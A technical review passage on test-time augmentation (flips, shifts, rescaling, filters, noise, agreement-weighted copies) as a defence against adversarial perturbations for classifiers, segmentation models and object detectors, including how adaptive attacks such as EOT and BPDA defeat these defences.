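Pérez and colleagues trained a classifier with TRADES but without shifted crops. Adding crops at test time then lowered its robust accuracy from 48.64% to between 41.39% and 47.04%. They conclude that copies help if and only if the model has trained on the same transformation. However, in their supplementary results, a classifier trained without flips still improved from 46.29% to 50.19% when they added a flipped copy. They suggest that this is because a mirrored photograph looks much like an ordinary one, whereas a crop with black padding along its edges does not. Copies seem to help when the model is accurate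 on them, whether or not it trained on that transformation.

### Averaging

A first-order approximation can estimate the benefit of averaging by treating the model's score as a linear function of small changes to the image. The merged score is the model's score for the correct answer, averaged over $K$ copies, where copy 1 is the original image.

Let $h_i$ be the gradient of copy $i$'s score with respect to the pixels of the original image. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes that score by $h_i \cdot \delta$. Assume that all $K$ gradients have the same length $G$ and that every pair has the same cosine similarity $r$. The gradients point the same way when $r = 1$ and are at right angles when $r = 0$. The attacker can choose any $\delta$ with an L2 norm of at most $\epsilon$.

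An attacker who ignores the copies moves the image directly against the original's gradient, so $\delta = -\epsilon h_1/G$. The original's score falls by $\epsilon G$ and each of the others by $r\epsilon G$. The average falls by

$$\frac{\epsilon G + (K-1)\,r\,\epsilon G}{K} = \epsilon G \cdot \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

An attacker who knows about the copies moves against the average gradient $\bar h$ instead. The merged score then falls by $\epsilon\|\bar h\|$, where

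$$\|\bar h\|^2 = \frac{K G^2 + K(K-1)\,r\,G^2}{K^2} = G^2 \cdot \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

The informed attack therefore keeps a fraction of its effect equal to the square root of the fraction the unaware attack keeps. With four copies and $r = 0.2$, the unaware attack keeps 40% of its effect and the informed attack keeps 63%.

| Similarity $r$ | Unaware, 4 copies | Informed, 4 copies | Unaware, very many copies | Informed, very many copies |
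|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 63% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 79% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 92% | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding copies soon stops helping, because the unaware attack always keeps at least $r$ of its effect and the informed attack at least $\sqrt{r}$. Lowering $r$ helps more than adding copies that resemble the existing ones. An informed attacker can also make up the loss with a larger budget. If the attack keeps 63% of its effect, a budget about 1.6 times as large restores the rest.

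Research on ensembles of separate models uses the same geometry. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses the cosine similarity of two models' gradients to measure how much attacks on them overlap. In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) calculate the share of possible directions that would lower the correct class's score in every model. This share is one half if the gradients are identical and about $1/2^K$ for $K$ independently trained models, whose gradients are roughly at right angles.

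For four such models, the share is about 6%, which makes the ensemble look safer than it is, because an attacker follows the average gradient instead of picking directions at random. This leads to a direction that works and, by the formula above, keeps 50% of the effect. Adam and Speciel themselves warn that three identical copies of one adversarially trained model may withstand attacks better than three diverse ordinary models.

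### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the transformations preserve the length of the perturbation. Flips preserve it, but a crop discards part of the perturbation and resizing changes the number of pixels that carry it, so the gradients may differ in length.

The type of budget also matters, because the L-infinity budgets that most experiments use let every pixel change by the full amount at once. If four copies depended on four separate sets of pixels, $r$ would be 0, yet an informed attacker could perturb all four at full strength. The formula is a better guide when the copies depend on the same pixels.

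Of the derivation's assumptions, score averaging fits detectors least well. Under pooled NMS and the voting rules, the result depends on how many copies the attack succeeds in. If an attacker has to change the outcome in $m$ copies, the largest equal effect on all of them is $\sqrt{(1+(m-1)r)/m}$ times the largest effect possible on one. The table applies this formula to four copies with $r = 0.2$ and, like the derivation, is idealised.

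| Merging rule | Force kept when hiding an object | Force kept when fabricating one |
|---|---|---|
| Any copy is enough (pooled NMS) | 63% (must succeed in 4 copies) | 100% (1 copy) |
| At least 3 of 4 copies | 77% (2 copies) | 68% (3 copies) |
| All 4 copies | 100% (1 copy) | 63% (4 copies) |

Copies therefore give no averaging benefit against fabrication under pooled NMS, or against vanishing under a unanimous vote. A vanishing attack designed without knowledge of the defence is less effective under pooled NMS than under averaging, because it lowers the score in the other three copies by only 20% as much as in the original, and any one of those copies can preserve the box.

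The linear approximation is also less accurate for detectors. A box disappears abruptly when its score falls below the confidence threshold. In a two-stage detector, changing the image changes the list of proposals. A perturbation meant to hide ten objects must lower ten scores in each copy, each with its own gradient.

### How similar the copies are in practice

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the closest measurement of $r$ in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*. Their defence shifts the image by whole pixels, aligns the network's internal features from all the copies and averages them. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies. They show that if the copies respond to the perturbation independently, averaging $N$ copies shrinks the disturbance to about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its original size, or 14% for 49 copies.

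Lao and colleagues then measured the correlation between the copies' responses in a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, under an attack computed through all the shifts. The mean correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.41, depending on the layer. They argue that these values support the assumption of independence because they are far from 1. With 49 copies, however, even a small correlation has a large effect. The square-root formula gives 33% for a correlation of 0.09 and 65% for 0.41, well above the 14% for independent copies.

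These correlations describe how features respond to one particular perturbation, so they are related to $r$ but not the same quantity. The attack may also have raised them, because it searched for a perturbation that works on every copy.

In the same paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 48.22% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-step gradient attack. Adding the shifted copies raised accuracy to 56.08% when the attacker ignored them and to 53.58% when the attacker computed gradients through every one. The informed attack lowered accuracy more, as the derivation predicts. The paper also reports results for AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, but only for an attacker unaware of the copies.

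Lao and colleagues tested several tasks in which position matters, but not object detection. On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset for segmentation, using 49 copies raised the mean IoU from 17.16% to 27.38% under one attack with a budget of 4/255, and from 0.47% to 9.06% under another. They added the copies to existing attack protocols only at test time, which suggests that the attackers did not know about them. On optical flow (estimating motion between two video frames), averaging features worked better than averaging final outputs, and a detector that merges finished boxes combines its copies at the output stage.

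### Flips and crops under a full attack

The most thorough test of ordinary flips and crops is still the 2021 study by Pérez and colleagues. They attacked the classifier and the transformed copies as one system, using AutoAttack, which combines two step-by-step gradient attacks, a third gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that uses only the model's scores. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks.

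| Classifier | Data and L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy without copies | With copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.18% | 29.81% |
| Undefended ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 0.72% | 1.68% |
| Defended, largest gain of seven | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.64% | 60.38% |
| Defended, smallest gain of seven | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.29% | 64.55% |
| Defended with Feature Denoising | ImageNet, 16/255 | 4.23% | 6.44% |

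After gaining 2.21 points on ImageNet, the classifier is still wrong on more than 93% of attacked images. On CIFAR-100, three defended models gained 1.29 points on average.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they show the best set of copies for each model. For the seven defended CIFAR-10 models, the average gain is about 2 points with the best sets and about 1.4 points with only a flipped copy added. Crops alone added little, and certain sets of crops slightly reduced robust accuracy for some models.

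A defence can appear to work because it makes gradients useless to the attacker, so Pérez and colleagues checked for this on a smaller TRADES model with ten copies. Raising the number of attack steps from 50 to 100 changed the model's accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the attack had converged. Raising the perturbation budget to 64/255 reduced accuracy to almost zero, as expected if the gradients are sound. Gradient-based attacks also did more damage than the random search. The gains from the copies therefore appear to be real, though small.

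The same experiment can be used to estimate $r$. Without copies, the model's accuracy fell from 80.96% on unattacked images to 48.69% at 8/255, or about 4 points for each 1/255 of budget. With copies, accuracy at 8/255 was 51.40%, about what the model without copies would score at 7.3/255. The copies therefore reduced the attack's effective budget to about 92% of its actual budget. For ten copies, the square-root formula then gives an $r$ of about 0.8. This estimate is rough, because the attack had an L-infinity budget and the model is not linear, but it suggests that flips and small crops leave the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier closely aligned.

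The study didn't measure gradient similarity directly, but its test of 81 crop positions fits the explanation. When the classifier received the original image together with one crop, robust accuracy tended to rise as the crop moved further from the centre, up to a point just short of the corners.

Pérez and colleagues also added the copies to two certified defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers. These defences classify many noisy versions of an image and prove that no perturbation below a certain L2 length, the certified radius, can change the answer. At the highest noise level, flips and crops increased the average radius by about 10% for randomized smoothing and 7% for SmoothAdv, a version that adds adversarial training. The guarantee still comes from the noise, and the copies presumably increase the radius by making the classifier more consistent on noisy images.

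### Perturbations made for detectors

The gains under attack described above, from flips and whole-pixel shifts, all come from classifiers or from models for tasks such as segmentation and optical flow. The evidence for detectors is older and mostly indirect. The clearest evidence is the shuffling experiment by Xie and colleagues, but a flip or a small shift preserves much more of a perturbation's arrangement than a shuffle does.

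Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, show how fragile a perturbation can be. An altered photograph of a Labrador made a ResNet-50 classifier report a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence. Removing one row of pixels lowered this to 50.25%, and cropping slightly more brought back a retriever label. Rotating the image by one degree also undid the attack, but increasing its brightness by 50% did not.

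The same kinds of perturbation had no visible effect on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Gurbaxani and Mishra attribute this to the way detectors crop out objects before classifying them. However, the perturbations were made for classifiers, and one made for ResNet-50 also failed on VGG16, another classifier, with no cropping involved. The perturbations may also have failed on the detectors because they didn't transfer between models. The examples are single images and don't show how well a perturbation made for a detector would work.

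*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) altered images of stop signs using three attack methods, printed them and photographed them from several distances. Most of the printed signs no longer fooled the YOLO detector, and the attacks failed more often at greater distances. A small test suggested that the viewing angle mattered too. Distance changes the sign's scale in the image, much as resizing does, but printing, lighting and the camera also alter the perturbation, so the effect of scale alone is unknown.

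The attacks in that study had not been designed to survive such changes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) describes perturbations for Faster R-CNN that were designed to survive them. A small perturbation was enough to hide a stop sign in a single image, but one that worked across different views required significant changes to the pattern, which made it far more conspicuous. With very large perturbations, some attacks carried over to physical objects, and simple defences failed to stop them.

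## Which transformations help

A transformation is useful as a defence if it disrupts the adversarial perturbation more than it disrupts the objects in the image. Small objects are most at risk because they lose detail first and their boxes tolerate only small errors. Most of the figures for filters, colour changes and noise are best-case results, because they come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the transformation.

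### Flips and shifts

A left-right flip keeps every pixel value, so small objects lose no detail and boxes map back exactly. It can change what an object means, though. A mirrored left-turn sign is a right-turn sign, so the system has to swap such labels or leave out the flip.

Flips are standard in detection software. MMYOLO, a library of YOLO detectors, uses six copies of each image by default, at three sizes with and without a flip, according to its *TTA Related Notes*. Ultralytics reports that a similar set raised YOLOv5's mAP on ordinary images from 0.504 to 0.516. The best evidence on flips under attack is still from Pérez and colleagues. Their defended CIFAR-10 classifiers gained about 1.4 points from a flipped copy when the attacker knew about the flip.

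Shifting an image by whole pixels also preserves the perturbation, except at the border. The size of the shift matters because a detector works on a grid. YOLOv3's three grids have cells 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide, so a shift of 32 pixels moves every feature by a whole number of cells. Away from the border, the detector returns the same boxes in new positions, and the perturbation works as before. A shift of a few pixels changes which pixels fall into which cell. Lao and colleagues used shifts of up to three pixels, which helped a CIFAR-10 classifier even against an informed attacker.

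### Rescaling, padding and cropping

The DeepLab v2 segmentation results showed that rescaling disrupts a perturbation much more than flipping does. However, DeepLab v2 was trained at all three of the image sizes whose outputs it merged, whereas most detectors that use test-time augmentation were not trained specifically for it. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* therefore repeated the test with FCN8, a segmentation network trained at one size. Merging outputs from several sizes also made FCN8 more robust, and averaging them worked about as well as keeping the most confident one.

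Segmentation also locates objects, but a segmentation model's outputs are merged pixel by pixel, with no boxes to match. Detection does require matching boxes, and shrinking the image makes this harder for small objects. If the detector places a box two pixels too far to the right in a half-size copy, the error becomes four pixels in the original image. The IoU with the true box is still 0.92 for an object 100 pixels wide, but it is 0.60 for one 16 pixels wide, barely above the 0.55 at which weighted boxes fusion groups two boxes.

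Enlarged copies avoid this problem and may disrupt a perturbation just as well. The perturbation fitted to half size had no effect on DeepLab v2 at full size. Enlarging is probably the better choice for scenes with distant pedestrians or small signs.

The best-known defence based on resizing picks its sizes at random. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes two steps that come before an unchanged classifier. The first resizes the image to a random width $W'$ and height $H'$. The second places the result at a random position in a larger frame of $W''$ by $H''$ pixels and fills the rest with zeros. The number of possible positions is

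$$(W'' - W' + 1)(H'' - H' + 1)$$

An image resized to 310 by 310 pixels, for example, can occupy 484 positions in a 331 by 331 frame. The sizes have to stay close to the original because larger changes considerably reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The classifier labels only this one random copy, so the method has no merging step.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the method came second in the defence track of a 2017 contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. The entry combined the random steps with an adversarially trained classifier, so the ranking doesn't show how much the randomness contributed. Attackers have since defeated the method by fitting perturbations to many sizes at once.

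Padding alone can also expose an attack. *TTP* (2025) pads images for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text. Padding barely changes the internal features of ordinary images but strongly changes those of attacked images, and the method uses this difference to decide which images need further treatment. In a detector, padding moves boxes by a known amount and leaves objects at their original size, unless the software then shrinks the padded image to a fixed input size. For example, padding a 640-pixel image to 704 pixels and shrinking it back makes everything about 9% smaller.

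Crops are harder to adapt from classifiers to detectors. Guo and colleagues chose them because they change the position of the perturbation, but each of their 30 crops covered only 16% of the image. A classifier can often recognise a dog from its head alone, but a detector has to find the edges of every object.

A random 90-pixel crop of a 224-pixel image has a 28% chance of containing the whole of a 20-pixel-square object at the centre. The crop has 135 possible positions along each axis, and 71 of them span the object, which gives a probability of $(71/135)^2$. For a 60-pixel object, the chance falls to 5%. Of 30 crops, about eight would contain the small object and one or two the larger one. No crop could contain an object wider than 90 pixels.

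Small objects benefit from crops 40% as wide as the image, since enlarging a crop to full size makes them 2.5 times as wide. Large objects need the full image, so a detector that uses crops should keep it among its copies.

### Blur, JPEG compression and other filters

Filters keep every object in place, so boxes need no mapping, but they remove detail. A common Gaussian blur, three pixels wide with a standard deviation of one pixel, replaces each pixel with 45% of its own value plus 27% of each neighbour's along each axis. Stripes that repeat every two pixels keep only 10% of their contrast, those that repeat every four keep 45%, and those that repeat every eight keep 84%. The blur therefore removes most of a perturbation made of fine noise, along with most of the fine detail in an object only a few pixels wide.

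JPEG compression divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks, splits each block into coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. It preserves sharp edges better than blurring does, but a 3×3-pixel filter erases any line one pixel wide, such as a distant pole.

The segmentation study tested JPEG compression and blur on the same model, DeepLab v2. The iterative attack, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, lowered the model's mean IoU to 15.5%, from about 72% on ordinary images. JPEG compression alone, at a random quality between 50 and 100, raised it to 47.7%, recovering more than half of the loss. Random blur alone raised it to 43.5%.

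Other attacks are more resistant. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested its own attack on SegNet, another segmentation model, with a budget of 16/255. JPEG compression helped only slightly and reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

Earlier work on classifiers showed that stronger filtering is not always better. *Shield* (2018) found that even mild JPEG compression recovered much of the accuracy lost to two attacks that search for small perturbations. Heavier compression generally recovered more accuracy under attacks with larger perturbations, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The best JPEG settings also beat median filtering. In *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019), JPEG compression, rescaling, blur and rotation had similar effects on attacked images, but a 3-by-3-pixel blur caused the most errors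 on ordinary images.

*MissClick* (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that read a screenshot and return the coordinates of the button to click. Without a filter, the attack made OS-Atlas click in the wrong place 75.07% of the time. JPEG compression at quality 75 and the three-pixel blur each reduced this to below 21%. They also lowered OS-Atlas's accuracy on ordinary screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25% and 80.82% respectively, perhaps because buttons and text are small. UGround's accuracy fell by less than one point. The attacker did not know about the filters, and the paper warns that its results do not establish robustness against one who does.

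There is less evidence for detectors. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) notes that research on such defences has focused mainly on classifiers. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* describes only one preprocessing defence, a trained filter network that lowers mAP on ordinary images.

Tests of simple filters on detectors give very different results. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used YOLOv8 to find stop signs. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) trained a network to produce perturbations that hide faces from a Faster R-CNN. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) designed a clothing pattern that hides people from thermal cameras and tested defences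 against it in digital images.

| Detector | Attack | Filter | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, stop signs | Random Gaussian noise | Median | mAP | 70.49% | 94.64% |
| YOLOv8, stop signs | FGSM, a single gradient step | Median | Precision | 89.74% | 97.32% |
| Faster R-CNN, faces | Trained perturbation network | JPEG, quality 75 | Faces found | 0.5% | 5% |
| YOLOv9, people in thermal images | Clothing pattern | Median | Attack success | 86.38% | 81.86% |

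The large gain in the first row is against random noise, which was not optimised to fool the detector. Precision in the second row doesn't count missed signs, so it can't show whether the filter restored the ones that the attack hid. The face and clothing attacks did far more damage, and the filters barely helped, even though neither attack was designed to withstand them. The face detector recovered most faces at very low JPEG quality, but compression that strong has its own drawbacks. The clothing pattern consists of large shapes that have to remain effective as a person moves, so a filter that removes fine noise changes it little.

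Transfer attacks can also resist transformations, even when they aren't designed to. Some attackers repeatedly transform the image while computing the perturbation so that it works better on other models. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) computed such perturbations on YOLOv5 for COCO images, and JPEG compression at quality 90 had only a limited effect on them. Quality 90 is mild compression, so a lower quality might have helped more.

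In *PatchZero* (2022), JPEG compression worked better against a patch attack than adversarial training, but less well than finding the patch and blanking it out. The attack used 100 steps of PGD to perturb a randomly placed square of 120 by 120 pixels, changing each value by up to 0.3. It targeted a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC and did not account for the compression. AP was 16.8% with adversarial training, 30.0% with JPEG and 41.5% with blanking, which was about 8 points below the score on ordinary images. *Segment and Complete* (2021) also found that removing the patch worked better than JPEG or smoothing.

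Heavy compression also harms ordinary detection. *BadDet+* (2026) tested JPEG compression as a defence against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a detector during training. On the FCOS and DINO detectors, compression weakened the trigger modestly but reduced mAP substantially. Even at quality 25, one of the two attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time.

### Colour, brightness and bit depth

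Changing an image's colour or brightness does not move the bounding boxes, but it leaves most of the perturbation in place. Halving the contrast, for example, halves both the perturbation and the contrast of the objects, so the perturbation is as strong relative to the objects as before. Any protection has to come from the model responding differently to the new colours.

Colour changes gave some protection in the DeepLab v2 test, but less than JPEG compression and blur. Random changes to hue, saturation and brightness raised the mean IoU under attack from 15.5% to 33.5%, and conversion to greyscale raised it to 25.2%. Neither helped once the attacker took it into account. Greyscale also removes information that some detectors need, such as the colour of a traffic light, and raising the brightness can wash out pale objects.

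Reducing the bit depth, or number of brightness levels, looks more promising because it rounds away small differences. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, give the rule for reducing a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^i - 1)\,x\right)}{2^i - 1}$$

Rounding pixel values to 3 bits, as Guo and colleagues did, leaves the allowed values about 36 levels apart on the 0 to 255 scale. If pixel values are spread evenly, a perturbation of 8 levels pushes about 22% of them across a rounding boundary, and the other 78% round to the same value as before. But each pixel that crosses changes by 36 levels instead of 8, so the average change is still 8 and the L2 length of the perturbation roughly doubles. Rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels, which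 may disrupt its pattern but does not reduce the average change.

With 6 bits, the allowed values are only 4 levels apart, so a perturbation of 8 levels survives almost intact. This is consistent with the results on detectors, where reducing thermal images to 6 bits lowered the success of the clothing attack only from 86.38% to 82.53% and had a limited effect on the transfer attacks computed on YOLOv5. Using fewer bits disrupts more of the perturbation but also merges a faint object with its background when their brightness differs by less than one step.

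Rounding works best against extremely small perturbations. In the segmentation study, changes of at most a quarter of a brightness level lowered every model's score by at least 9%. Saving such an image with whole-number pixel values would remove most of the perturbation.

### Added noise

Adding noise does not remove a perturbation, because every noisy copy still contains all of it. Suppose a model's score were a linear function $w \cdot x$ of the pixels. For an attacked image $x + \delta$ and random noise $n$ with a mean of zero, the average score over many noisy copies would be

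$$\mathbb{E}\left[w \cdot (x + \delta + n)\right] = w \cdot (x + \delta)$$

which is the score of the attacked image without any noise. Noise can therefore help only because real models are not linear. An attack may have found a small region where the model gives the wrong answer, and noise can move a copy out of it.

Sharad and colleagues tested this idea on classifiers. Their method adds random noise to every pixel and then reduces the bit depth or smooths the image. Against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence, it was more robust than the same filtering without noise, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly. The classifier needed no retraining on noisy images, although Guo and colleagues had suggested that transformations work better if the model has trained on them. Attackers who also knew the defence still defeated it, but more noise forced them to take more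 steps or make larger changes to the image.

Noise particularly harms the detection of small objects. Suppose an object is 10 levels brighter than its background and the added noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels. Averaged over an object of 60 by 60 pixels, the noise shrinks to about 0.4 levels, so the object stands out clearly. Over 6 by 6 pixels, it shrinks only to about 4 levels, and the detector can easily miss the object or draw a loose box around it.

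The YOLOv8 study found that a defence combining random resizing, padding and noise did poorly on images that were already noisy. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* attributes this to further disruption of already unstable features. Unlike the other transformations, Gaussian noise can support a mathematical guarantee, given enough noisy copies.

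### Filtered copies weighted by agreement

A defence can also combine several transformations and give more weight to the copies that agree. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) does this for image classifiers with a method called SAFER, which uses the original image and four random copies. Each copy receives up to three operations, at least one of which must be a Gaussian blur or a low-pass filter, which removes fine patterns. The other operations include noise, changes of colour and contrast, reduced bit depth, shifts, shears and rotations.

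For each copy $v$, the method calculates $r_v$, the average correlation between its internal features and those of the other copies. It discards the copy $m$ with the lowest agreement and gives each remaining copy the weight

$$w_v = \frac{\max(r_v, 0)}{\sum_{u \neq m} \max(r_u, 0)}$$

Suppose the original image has an agreement of 0.2 and the four filtered copies have 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. The method drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.25, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.25. The filters are meant to weaken the perturbation in the copies, so the original should stand out by disagreeing with them.

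Koziak and Guo tested SAFER with Tent, a test-time adaptation method that updates the classifier on each batch of incoming images. The table shows accuracy on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The attacker computed 20-step PGD perturbations on a different model, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and did not know about the defence.

| Defence added to Tent | No images attacked | All images attacked |
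|---|---|---|
| None | 85.35% | 27.83% |
| Blur | 85.05% | 37.60% |
| Low-pass filter | 83.55% | 65.86% |
| JPEG | 84.59% | 75.82% |
| Original and four copies, equal weights | 84.34% | 76.78% |
| The same, weighted by agreement | 84.46% | 78.36% |
| The same, with the worst copy dropped | 84.55% | 79.83% |

Most of the benefit in this test seems to come from filtering. JPEG compression alone recovers 48 of the 52 points that the full method recovers, with one pass through the model instead of five. Five equally weighted copies recover only one point more than JPEG, and the merging rule adds another three. The paper argues that the merging rule, and not just the number of copies, is responsible for the gains.

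Some of the gain also comes from protecting Tent's updates, which attacked images can corrupt. A model that isn't updated is closer to ordinary test-time augmentation. On the paintings in PACS, such a classifier labelled 12.40% of attacked images correctly. Averaging its predictions over the copies of each image raised accuracy to about 47% by the end of the test, compared with about 75% for Tent with the full method.

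On ordinary images, SAFER usually lowered Tent's accuracy by one or two points on PACS, but on one part of OfficeHome, another image dataset, accuracy fell from 56.43% to 51.16%. Most of the improvement under attack came from the first two randomly transformed copies, and using more than three operations per copy reduced accuracy. An attack computed through the random transformations reduced the method's accuracy on the PACS paintings to about 6–7%.

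A detector could not use SAFER as it stands. The method calculates agreement over a batch of 64 images and applies the same weights to every image, whereas a car's detector usually processes one frame at a time. The features describe the whole image, so a copy could agree well with the others overall even if the detector missed a pedestrian in it. Rotations of up to 30 degrees would also produce loose bounding boxes, and the strongest blur keeps only about 10% of the contrast in detail that repeats every eight pixels. A version for detectors would need milder filters and a separate agreement score for each object.

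### The families compared

Winter and colleagues warn that studies of detectors use such different datasets and measures that the defences they test are nearly impossible to compare. The gains below also come from different tasks, models and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the transformations.

| Family | Attack and task | Measured gain | Cost on ordinary images | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
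| Flips | AutoAttack on defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, attacker informed | About 1.4 points | Almost none | Good for classifiers, indirect for detectors |
| Small shifts | 20-step gradient attack on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, attacker informed | 5.4 points | Objects at the border may be cut | Moderate for classifiers, indirect for detectors |
| Rescaling | Iterative attack on DeepLab v2 segmentation, fitted to one size | Share of score kept rises from 15.5% to 91.9% | Shrinking harms small objects | Good for segmentation, but only against unaware attackers |
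| Random resizing and padding | Attacks in the 2017 contest for classifiers | Second place, combined with adversarial training | Small if the size changes little | Weak, because the contest did not isolate the effect |
| Crops | Four attacks on an ImageNet classifier, attacker unaware | From almost 0% to 40–60% accuracy | Large objects may not fit | Moderate for classifiers, weak for detectors |
| JPEG | Transfer PGD on PACS classifiers; face attack on Faster R-CNN | 48 points; 4.5 points | 0.8 points on PACS, substantial for detectors at low quality | Direct but mixed for detectors |
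| Blur and median filters | Attack on OS-Atlas; clothing pattern on YOLOv9 | Attack success falls by over 54 points; by 4.5 points | 3.4 points on OS-Atlas | Direct but mixed for detectors |
| Colour changes | Iterative attack on DeepLab v2 segmentation | Mean IoU rises by 10–18 points | About 2% at most | Weak, because the gain disappears against informed attackers |
| Fewer bits (6-bit) | Clothing pattern on YOLOv9 | Attack success falls by 3.9 points | Faint objects may merge with the background | Direct for detectors, and the effect is small |
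| Noise with filtering | Several attacks on classifiers, attacker unaware of the defence | More robust than filtering alone | Small for classifiers | Moderate for classifiers, weak for detectors |
| Filtered copies weighted by agreement | Transfer PGD on PACS classifiers with Tent | 52 points | 0.8 points on PACS, up to about 5 on OfficeHome | Good for classifiers, but only against unaware attackers |

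## Attackers who know the transformations

Most of the gains in the comparison above are against attacks computed on the detector without augmentation. Such tests show how well a perturbation survives transformations it wasn't designed for. An adaptive attack takes the transformations into account when computing the perturbation.

The transformations are hard to keep secret because detection libraries publish their default flips and image sizes. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* cites Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. In test-time augmentation, the closest thing to a key is the random choice of transformation, but attackers can develop their attacks using random transformations of their own.

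### Averaging over the transformations

Expectation over transformation (EOT) fits a perturbation to many transformed versions of an image at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it for printed pictures and solid objects, which a camera sees from changing angles. It has since become a standard way to test defences that transform their input. The tester follows the gradient of the expected loss,

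$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(f(t(x')), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x'} L(f(t_j(x')), y)$$

where $T$ is the distribution of transformations, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are transformations drawn afresh at every step. The rest of the attack works as before, with small steps and a fixed budget. In a detector, the loss for each copy has to use that copy's coordinates, so if a copy is mirrored, the tester mirrors the target boxes too.

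Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception-v3 classifier, with random changes of scale, angle, position, brightness and noise. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy on random views from 70.0% to 0.9%, and the classifier gave 96.4% of the attacked views the attacker's chosen label. The attack penalised visible differences instead of capping the perturbation, so these figures can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed budget such as 8/255. They also note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

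Some transformations have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. With backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the tester runs the real transformation forwards but uses the gradient of a similar, smooth function. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged. This is reasonable for JPEG, whose output looks much like its input, but not for a crop, which moves pixels a long way.

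The segmentation study combined the two methods to attack DeepLab v2, averaging over 10 samples per step and treating JPEG compression as the identity function. Random colour changes and greyscale conversion gave no protection against this attack, and random JPEG compression and blur gave only a little.

The study also tested attackers who expect the wrong transformation. Perturbations fitted to JPEG or blur worked poorly when the model used greyscale or colour changes instead. Perturbations fitted to greyscale carried over best to the other transformations, so an attacker may not need to guess correctly even if the defender keeps the choice secret.

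### The Barrage of Random Transforms

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of many image transformations in random order. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, and reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training on ImageNet.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, whose original code was not public. They attacked it using the exact gradient of each transformation that had one. The table shows accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks used EOT and ran for 40 steps with an L-infinity budget of 16/255.

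| How the attack computed gradients | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

The better gradients cut BaRT's robust accuracy from 52.32% to 25.24%. Using the imitation networks worked less well than ignoring the transformations. Each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves pixels further. One bad imitation can also spoil the gradient for the whole chain of transformations. Flips, whole-pixel shifts, blurs and ordinary resizing have exact gradients, so testing a detector on copies made with them doesn't require imitation networks.

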